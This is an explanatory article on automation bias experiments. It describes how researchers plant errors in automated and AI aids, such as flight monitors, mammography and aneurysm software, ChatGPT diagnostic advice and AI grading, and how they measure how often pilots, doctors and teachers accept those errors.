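# Automation bias experiments: measuring how often people accept planted AI errors

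## What these experiments measure

An automation bias experiment measures how often people go along with a computer that is wrong. Participants do a task with the help of an automated aid, which may be anything from a warning message to a system that proposes a diagnosis. The experimenter makes the aid's output wrong on some items, then counts how many of those wrong outputs turn up in the participants' answers. Psychologists began running such experiments on simulated flights in the 1990s because they suspected that cockpit computers were producing new errors while removing old ones. Medical researchers soon ran similar experiments, and researchers now apply the method to how people use advice from AI.

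In a single trial, for example, a radiologist grades a mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. She sees a suggested grade beside the image and believes it comes from a new AI product. The suggestion is wrong, but she can examine the image herself and is free to disagree. The experimenter records whether she enters the correct grade, the suggested one or another.

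The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment of this kind, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced readers graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

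### Why experimenters plant the errors

Watching people use a real system yields few errors to study, because a good aid seldom fails. If it errs once in a hundred cases, an observer has to watch five hundred cases, on average, to see five errors. In many real cases, nobody knows the right answer at the time, so nobody can say whether the person who followed the aid made a mistake. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, considered recording family doctors' use of live prescribing software but built a simulator instead. This was partly because she had little information on how often the live software erred, so she could not work out how many surgeries to monitor. She accepts that the simulator made the study somewhat less realistic.

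A planted error is a wrong or missing output that the experimenter, who knows the right answer, has inserted or has selected from an aid's real outputs. The experiments share a basic design. The task has right answers, and the aid, real or simulated, gives outputs that the experimenter knows in advance, usually more of them right than wrong. The participant has another source of information, such as a gauge or the image itself, that could expose the error. The experimenter records the participant's final answer and, in some designs, the answer given before seeing the advice. The results also need a comparison, and the best is usually the unaided baseline, which is how well similar people do on the same items without an aid.

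The experiments study people who could have checked the aid against another source of information, which is why accepting its errors can be called "bias". A person who cannot check anything is behaving sensibly by following an aid that is nearly always right, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. The usual formal definition comes from Kathleen Mosier, one of the originators of the concept, and her colleagues. Under this definition, people use the aid's cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software.

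The definition distinguishes two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong output from the aid, as when the spelling checker underlines a correct word and the writer changes it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the checker fails to flag a misspelt word and the writer misses it too. Goddard notes a related division by Dixon (2006), who used "reliance" for what people do when the aid signals that all is well and "compliance" for what they do when it calls for action.

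Automation complacency, a related concept, means watching the aid, or the process it supervises, less closely than the job requires because the operator assumes that everything is fine. A person with automation bias, by contrast, may look at all the information and still defer to the aid. The two are hard to separate in omission errors. When an aid gives no alert and the operator misses the fault, he may have stopped looking, or he may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that there was no fault. His recorded responses are the same either way. Goddard therefore treats commission errors as the clearer evidence of automation bias.

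Overreliance and underreliance describe outcomes, with no claim about their cause:

| | The aid's output is right | The aid's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | appropriate reliance | overreliance |
| The person rejects it | underreliance | appropriate rejection |

A participant who rejected all of the aid's answers would show no overreliance but would be a poor user of a good aid. To detect this, experimenters must also look at the items where the aid was right. A participant can also overrely without automation bias, by checking the evidence carefully, misreading it, and independently making the same mistake as the aid.

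Researchers measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking people about it, but they have to observe reliance because it is behaviour. The two can differ sharply, so a questionnaire alone can make people look more cautious than they are. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco who received a false message of an engine fire. During their preparation, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

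### The flight experiment of 1999

That simulation was part of the research programme in which the concept took shape. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and later at San Francisco State University, spent several years studying the errors people make with cockpit automation. In their early experiments, people missed things when the aid was silent, but they might have missed the same things with no aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving the same simulated flight task to people with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in full what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of students and error rates that Aviation Today took from the published paper.

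Eighty students flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with their aircraft's symbol, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they had to press a coloured button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when one or several gauges went into the red. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight trials contained 100 such events.

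Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them which action to take. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore tell which was right whenever the aid and the instruments disagreed. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

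When the aid was silent, the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six events on average, or 41%. Those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing at all, so these are failures to notice and not wrong button presses. (Her discussion also gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.)

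The students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or 65%. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The omission result is better supported because it has a baseline. The 65% acceptance rate has none, because students without an aid received no directives and so could not follow wrong ones. Still, probably few of them would have pressed a reset button for gauges that read normal, since everyone could see the instruments.

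The total score in this experiment depends heavily on how many errors the experimenter chooses to plant, so it is a poor guide to whether a real aid is worth having. The paper's abstract states that participants without automation outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid. Skitka's figures support this for the six events on which the aid was silent, but over the whole session the aided students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly and the unaided students 83.68. The aided group was ahead by about eleven on the 88 events where the aid was right (83.03 against 71.85) and lost about six of that lead on the twelve planted errors. If the experimenters had planted errors on a quarter of the events and the students had behaved the same way, the aided group would have finished behind. The rates on the planted errors depend less directly on how many are planted, though people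 may become warier of an aid they often catch making mistakes.

The aid was right 94% of the time, both in giving notice of events and in its directives, but the students estimated both figures at about 81% or 82%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Students who guessed a higher rate of wrong directives made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (Skitka's summary states the reverse, but the signs in her table fit only this reading.) Errors were more strongly associated with agreeing that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This fits the idea that people hand over part of the job and then stop doing it, although the students answered these questions after the flights and may have been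 describing what they had just done.

Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs, gives a reason to count the two kinds of error separately. Participants who were taught about both kinds made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary training. The extra teaching had no effect on omission errors.

### The early clinical reviews

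Later work in medicine cites an estimate that wrong advice from a computer raises wrong decisions by 26%. The estimate comes from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), and Goddard's thesis explains how the review was done. She narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 relevant studies, then pooled four that had similar methods and a group working without the computer's advice. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) had participants interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs) with or without an incorrect computer reading attached. Sowan (2006) had nurses look for medication errors by checking against either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

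| Experiment | Wrong decisions with the erroneous aid | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson (ECGs) | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 |
| Tsai (ECGs) | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 |
| Southern (ECGs) | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 |
| Sowan (drug orders) | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 |
| Pooled | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 | 1.26 |

The 26% comes from a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which is the chance of a wrong decision with wrong advice divided by the chance with no advice. People decided wrongly 54% of the time with the wrong advice and 42% of the time without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The tasks were hard, and many participants reached the wrong answer without advice, so the 26% is not the share of wrong advice that people accept.

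Goddard calls her analysis small and indicative. Three ECG experiments carry 87% of the statistical weight, so the result is mostly about one kind of reading task. The fourth experiment, with nurses, is less comparable because a computer-generated order form is not quite advice. Goddard introduces all four as papers that found accuracy fell when the aid was wrong, so it is unclear whether she left out comparable studies that found no fall. Four studies are also too few to test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. For doctors reading ECGs, the direction of the effect looks secure, but its size is much less certain. The effect could still matter a good deal to patients. In Southern's experiment, 17 of 56 junior doctors with the wrong reading recommended urgent treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 without it.

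Goddard reports a second measure, from four other studies that recorded people's answers before and after they consulted the system. In 6% to 11% of cases, people changed a right answer to a wrong one. She regards this as the clearest measure of automation bias because it leaves out people who were already wrong. People also corrected wrong answers after consulting the systems. In Friedman's study (1999), 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, and in Westbrook's (2005), the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

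*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment that included an unaided group, found a much larger effect than the pooled 26%. Incorrect computer alerts increased prescribing errors by 86.6%, while correct ones reduced them by 58.8%. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, the reverse of what Skitka found with her students. There is no reason to expect one number for automation bias in general, and Goddard complains that studies rarely state how reliable their aid was, which makes their rates hard to compare.

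### From older aids to current AI

The 74 studies in Goddard's review date from 1993 to 2009, so none involved anything like a present-day language model. Most of the aids did one job. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, covers general-purpose AI, which at least 700 million people use every week. Bengio and colleagues include risks to human autonomy among the technology's systemic risks, and they caution that evidence about AI's risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

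They call the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that a system may do very well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. This affects how far the older results apply. Skitka's students had an aid with a steady error rate on a few kinds of event, and gauges that were always right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract and then about a rash can't rely on a steady error rate, and often has no reliable way to check the answers. An acceptance rate measured on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other, even for the same person and system.

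The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, confident prose from an AI makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer than a bare alert would, but found no study that had tested this directly.

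## Choosing the task and planting the errors

People often accept subtle planted errors but rarely crude ones, so the acceptance rate depends heavily on the experimenter's design choices, beginning with the task.

The experimenter needs a task whose right answers she can establish without the aid. This is easy with arithmetic and harder in medicine. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on twenty brain scans. Two senior neuroradiologists had examined the scans separately and agreed about all of them, but only one patient had also had the more invasive X-ray test that is the gold standard. If both experts made the same mistake about a scan, a participant who accepted the software's supposed error would be right.

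Establishing the right answer is harder with fictional patients. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write 15 breast imaging cases. No biopsy could confirm a diagnosis, so the right answer was the one two radiologists agreed on.

### Real failures or written errors

Kim and colleagues used real errors from commercial aneurysm-detection software that a radiology practice in Munich ran routinely. They searched the practice's records for scans on which the software had marked an aneurysm that was not there, and chose ten of these and ten on which all the marks were correct. The false marks were on harmless features, such as a loop in a blood vessel. An experimenter inventing false marks might have put them where no software would.

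The drawback is that she can use only the errors she finds. Software may fail mostly on items that people also find hard, so a low score on those items could come from their difficulty rather than from the aid. The same problem arises when researchers choose questions because a chatbot gets them wrong. Kim and colleagues addressed this by having every radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

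Experimenters have more control when they write the errors themselves. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made two versions of each case, identical except for the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer and a statement interpreting it. In one version the estimate was right, and in the other it was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each of 20 radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, got one of two test forms, and any case with the right estimate on one form had the wrong estimate on the other. The junior residents recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time with right estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Since both figures come from the same 15 cases, harder cases can't explain the gap. A real product might never make errors like these, though.

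An experimenter can get much of both benefits by collecting a system's real errors and writing a corrected version of each. Half of the participants then see the original output and half see the corrected version.

### Wrong answers or missing alerts

A wrong answer can produce a commission error, and a missing alert can produce an omission error. Missing alerts suit aids that are normally silent, such as alarms and software that marks suspicious areas. A chatbot always replies, but an experimenter can get a similar effect by leaving something important, such as a dangerous drug interaction, out of the reply.

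*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with missing alerts, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment needed the unaided figure because the readers missed more than a quarter of these cancers even without the AI. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, which gave them information that a count of omission errors couldn't. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had failed to mark them.

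Kim's radiologists might have been especially likely to miss an aneurysm when the software failed to mark it. Many of them assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. But Kim and colleagues chose scans because they had false marks, so their experiment leaves this open.

People may also act on a false alarm they do not believe. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. An experimenter should therefore ask for the judgement and the action separately, as Kim and colleagues did. Their inexperienced readers recommended a further MRI scan for 9 of 30 falsely marked spots without the software and for 21 of 30 with it. They also rated the same spots as more suspicious with the software, so legal caution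 explains at most part of the increase.

### How convincing the error is, and what it costs to check

The wrong risk estimates in the breast imaging study were more convincing to junior residents than to senior ones. On a confidence scale from 1 to 5, junior residents gave the wrong estimates a median of 3. Senior residents gave them a median of 1, and gave the right estimates a median of 5. Senior residents also recommended the right next step about as often with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%). This may mean that they resist automation bias, or only that errors of 33 points or more are too crude to fool them. Testing subtler errors would help to show which.

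Difficulty also affects how often people accept errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led participants to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. An experimenter who plants both near misses and gross errors should report the results for each separately, since the average depends on the proportion of each.

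Checking the aid's answer can take anything from a glance at a gauge to an hour's reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the effort of checking could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked region, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review describes this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. An experiment could test it by showing some participants the evidence beside the aid's answer and placing the evidence several clicks away for others. Recording the clicks would also show who checked.

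Time spent is a weaker sign of checking. Kim's radiologists took 136 seconds per scan with the software and 179 without it, but they may have saved that time by skipping parts of the scan or by finding aneurysms sooner. They were also told to look at the software's marks before the original images. People who study the evidence first might well accept fewer errors, so the experimenter has to choose the order deliberately and report it.

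### Norming the items

Norming means testing the items beforehand on people who resemble the participants but have no aid. For each item, the experimenter records how many people answer correctly and which wrong answers the others give. If only 5% get an item right without help, and 90% of participants then accept the aid's wrong answer, the result mostly measures the participants' lack of knowledge.

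In the breast imaging study, junior residents graded cancers correctly on the BI-RADS scale 44% of the time when shown a correct estimate and 16% when shown a wrong one. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that the low 44% figure may partly reflect a gap in skill. A pre-test without estimates would have measured that gap.

Items that nearly everyone gets right unaided are worth keeping, because they can be the most informative. In Skitka's experiment, students working without the aid missed almost none of the events it failed to flag, which makes the aided students' misses on those events striking. The errors worth dropping are those that everyone rejects when they appear in the aid's output, because they cannot distinguish careful participants from careless ones and may alert both to the purpose of the experiment. Finding them takes a second small pilot, with the aid switched on.

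The unaided readings that Kim and his colleagues collected are a good example of norming data, although they were part of the main experiment. The table shows how often each group of three radiologists was certain that a falsely marked spot was not an aneurysm. Each radiologist rated ten spots.

| Readers | Without the software | With the software's false marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
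| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the software, the groups were almost equally confident about these spots, so a difference in skill at judging them probably doesn't explain the difference in the last column. But with three people in each group, one unusual radiologist could have changed the result.

Another approach is to train participants until they can do the task. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people with no medical training to find cancers in mammograms. They used only cancers that were easy to see once someone looked at them, and repeated the training until each participant could point them out. Any later misses were therefore unlikely to happen because participants didn't know what a cancer looked like.

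### How many errors

Experimenters plant far more errors than a good aid would make, because more errors give more data. Skitka planted 12 among 100 events, and half of Kim's scans had a false mark. With one error per person, the experimenter can estimate a rate for the group but learns almost nothing about individuals. With five, each person's acceptance rate can range from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

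The number of planted errors affects how people respond to each one. The best evidence comes from research on visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target was present. According to a summary by Kunar and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

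It also occurs in clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well specialists found the same breast cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a session where it was common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade press report, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in clinical work and 12% in the session where cancer was common.

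When targets are rare, people seem to give up searching sooner and to want more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before reporting a target (the criterion). At low prevalence, the criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but the direction is hardly in doubt.

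If people respond to an aid's errors as they do to targets they search for in a picture, planting more errors will make them readier to object but no better at telling right from wrong. They will accept a smaller share of the errors and also reject more of the correct output. An experiment with many planted errors would then underestimate the share of errors people accept from a real product that seldom fails, even though such a product causes fewer errors in total.

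The comparison has limits. An error in a written answer differs from a tool hidden in a photograph. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, does cite an experiment with automated systems that had a similar result. People noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though never as many as when they did the job by hand. But most of the search studies put targets in 2% to 5% of pictures, and few used low rates above 10%, so they give little idea of how people behave when a quarter of an aid's answers are wrong. The effect also does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

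Some of the misses also come from haste. People respond faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many of the misses are easy to prevent. Kunar and colleagues therefore let participants correct their last response, and automation bias researchers could do the same.

In the pooled studies, telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift by nearly one standard deviation. Kunar and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers. These participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. In ordinary use, nobody tells people that they have just accepted an error, so an experimenter who wants to know how people treat an aid in ordinary use should give no feedback until the end.

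An experimenter can keep the error rate low by recruiting more people and giving each of them a single error, but she then can't estimate each person's acceptance rate. If she can recruit two groups, she can give them the same planted errors among different numbers of correct items and see whether the acceptance rate changes. A high error rate may also be unfair to the participants, since it affects what a sensible person would do.

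### Where to put them

Most experimenters begin with some correct output, because people who see an error right away may never come to trust the aid. Kim and colleagues showed their radiologists five correctly marked scans before starting. After that, the errors should come at irregular intervals and in a different order for each participant. If the same item always comes last, participants will be tired or hurried when they reach it, and the experimenter may mistake the effects of fatigue or haste for an effect of the item.

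### The mammogram experiment as a model

The mammogram experiment described earlier, from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), combines many of these choices in a design that others can easily copy. Of its 27 radiologists, 11 were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) illustrates the simulated AI product's interface, which could lay a heatmap over the image as a real product might.

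The first set of ten mammograms had only correct suggestions. All 12 wrong suggestions were in the second set, where they made up 30% of the suggestions, or 24% of those in the whole session. The radiologists got faster as they went on, so they spent less time on later errors than on earlier ones. The order of the mammograms was random within each set, which helps keep this change in speed from favouring particular mammograms.

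| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers graded between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced readers between five and six. Inexperienced readers were also the most biased towards suggestions that were too high, scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

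The experiment had no unaided arm, in which radiologists would have graded the same mammograms without suggestions. The drop of about 60 points for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have graded 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have graded 70% correctly, the help was about 10 points and the harm about 50. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, that difference also explains some of the drop.

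The comparison between groups has the same weakness. Very experienced readers may have done better on the 12 mammograms because they were less inclined to follow the AI, or because they were better at grading difficult mammograms. Kim's unaided readings make it possible to roughly distinguish these explanations, but Dratsch's figures do not. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the grades had no consequences. It concludes that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but that the experiment does not estimate how much it does so in routine screening.

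### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people answer 20 questions about a rental contract with the help of an AI assistant. Each question has four possible answers, and the assistant recommends one. The contract is open in another window, so participants can check any recommendation by finding the relevant clause, which takes about a minute.

The experimenter first collects eight mistakes that a real assistant made about such contracts. In one, the assistant gives the notice period as two months because it overlooked a later clause that makes it three for long-standing tenants. She then norms the items and drops three questions: one because only 15% of people answer it correctly without the assistant, one because two lawyers disagree about the right answer, and one because everyone in a small pilot rejects the assistant's answer. Without the assistant, people answer the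 remaining five questions correctly 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time, an average of 70%.

These five become the planted errors, and the assistant's other 15 answers are correct. The assistant always answers the first four questions correctly, and the remaining 16 come in a random order for each participant. Participants get no feedback during the session. Because a quarter of the assistant's answers are wrong, participants may well become warier than they would be with a more accurate assistant.

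The 200 participants will give 1,000 answers to the five questions with planted errors. People working unaided get 70% right, so about 300 of these answers would have been wrong without the assistant, and some of those would have matched the planted errors by chance.

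## Choosing what to compare with

Suppose 40% of the answers in an experiment match the planted errors. That figure alone doesn't show that the aid did harm. Some people would have given the same wrong answers without the aid, and others might have followed a colleague's bad advice just as readily. The experimenter needs a comparison, and the right one depends on what she wants to know.

Researchers can test whether an aid helps people by comparing those who use it with people working without it. To measure how much the aid's mistakes hurt performance, they can use a comparison group whose aid makes no mistakes. They can test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine by telling some participants that it came from a person. They can also ask for an answer before and after showing the advice, to see whose minds it changed.

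### People with no aid

A hospital deciding whether to buy diagnostic software needs to know how well its doctors do without it. An experimenter who includes an unaided group can compare it with the aided group, separately for items the aid gets right and items it gets wrong. She can then work out how often an aid could be wrong before it did more harm than good.

The figures from Skitka's flight experiment are enough for this calculation. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students who had it did about 12.7 percentage points better than students who didn't. On the 12 planted errors, they did about 51.6 points worse. If *e* is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, the aid does more good than harm as long as

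12.7 × (1 − *e*) > 51.6 × *e*

which is true when *e* is below about 20%. An aid that was wrong on 5% of events would have been well worth having, even though the students followed most of its wrong directives. The calculation assumes that people treat each error in the same way however many there are, which the research on rare targets gives reason to doubt. It also counts every mistake as equally serious. In medicine, a single missed cancer may outweigh many small improvements.

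Comparing people's accuracy with and without AI sometimes shows that they do better without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell below their baseline, to 61.7%, when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model.

Comparison with an unaided group is not enough to measure the harm from AI errors if the aid is rarely wrong. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of whether access to a language model improves diagnosis, using 60 physicians with training in AI. An overall improvement in such a trial could hide the harm done in the few cases where the model was wrong. Planted errors make that harm large enough to measure.

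The unaided group should have everything the aided group has except the aid. If the aided doctors can also search the internet and the others can't, the experimenter is partly measuring the effect of internet access. She can use different people for the two groups or test the same people twice. Testing the same people removes differences in skill between the groups, but they may remember the items or improve with practice. She can reduce both problems by leaving several weeks between sessions and having half the participants start with the aid.

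### People whose aid makes no mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave all participants an aid. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 got unaltered recommendations.

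Both groups diagnosed the same six cases, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), so differences in case difficulty can't explain the result. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the proposed next steps.

The doctors who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the researchers report 14.0 points as their main result.

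The 14.0 is an adjusted figure. Random assignment makes groups alike in the long run, but with only 22 doctors in each, one group may happen to contain better diagnosticians or complete more of the easier cases. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate what the difference between the groups would have been without such imbalances. Here the adjustment increased the difference, so the doctors who saw the errors had a slight advantage on the factors in the model, and the raw averages understated the harm. The adjustment also increased the difference in the doctors' first-choice diagnoses, from a raw 14.4 points (76.1% against 90.5%) to 18.3.

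Even 14 points probably understates the effect of reading a flawed recommendation, because the average covers all six cases and only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others can't have been misled by it, so if those who consulted it account for the whole loss, they lost roughly 33 points on the flawed cases. These figures are rough because a doctor who noticed one error might also have ignored good advice on a later case.

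The scores do not measure how often doctors accepted the errors, because doctors could lose points for weak evidence or earn them for sensible next steps whether or not they accepted ChatGPT's diagnosis.

The trial also doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. As in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, the difference combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an aid therefore needs an unaided group, while a developer deciding how much to spend on making an existing aid more accurate is better off comparing with a group given correct advice.

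*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, tested nudges as a remedy. Nudges are small prompts meant to change people's behaviour without forcing them. Testing a remedy calls for a different comparison, in which both groups see the same planted errors and only one gets the remedy. The difference between the groups measures the remedy's effect, but not how much harm the errors still do.

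### The same advice from a person

People also follow bad advice from other people. If they accept an error from a colleague as readily as from a computer, the problem isn't specific to automation, and a warning about AI may not address it. An experimenter can test this by giving everyone the same wrong advice and changing only what she tells them about its source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some teachers that a fellow teacher had given the score and others that an AI system had, and they also varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers could revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from an objective rating of the work, a distance they called the grading fairness gap. More than 1,300 teachers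 from Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger for teachers who believed the score came from an AI system. When the score was too lenient, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two labels.

The 22% is a relative difference. Suppose teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score left the mark 10 points too low on average (an invented figure). Teachers who thought an AI system had given it would then leave the mark 12.2 points too low, so most of the error would occur whichever source they were told. Some of the gap between the teachers' marks and the objective rating may also be honest disagreement, which a third group marking the work with no suggested score would have revealed.

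Teachers corrected lenient scores to about the same extent whichever label they saw, but not necessarily fully. An experimenter who planted only lenient errors would have concluded that the AI label made no difference, and one who planted only harsh errors might have concluded that teachers defer to AI in general. When errors can go in two directions, it is therefore worth planting both kinds and reporting the results separately.

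Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The data give this some support, since teachers who saw a harsh score from the AI system credited it with more ability and responsibility, and these beliefs statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. But the researchers measured the beliefs rather than assigning them, so something correlated with them could be the real cause. The teachers most likely to let a harsh AI score stand were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers also expressed distrust of AI while accepting its harsh scores. Like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message, they would have looked more cautious on a questionnaire than they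 were in practice.

People also infer quality from a label. Someone who believes that AI systems grade more accurately than teachers has reason to change an AI's score less. An experimenter can't distinguish this from a special deference to machines unless she controls what participants believe about accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, held accuracy constant to address this. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians invented cases of possible urinary tract infection and a diagnostic signal. Some physicians saw the signal labelled as an AI prediction, and others saw it labelled as the result of a dipstick test, which they use routinely. The physicians made decisions before and after seeing the signal, so the researchers could measure how much those decisions changed under each label.

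### The same person before and after advice

Psychologists use the term "judge-advisor system" for experiments in which a participant, the judge, gives an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The experimenter needs to record both answers to tell whether the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one or the participant was wrong from the start.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar in age and education, they chose members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst,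 with a reminder of their own first answer, and could keep that answer or change it. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Their main analysis used the five easier aircraft that each participant saw, because participants could check those recommendations by eye.

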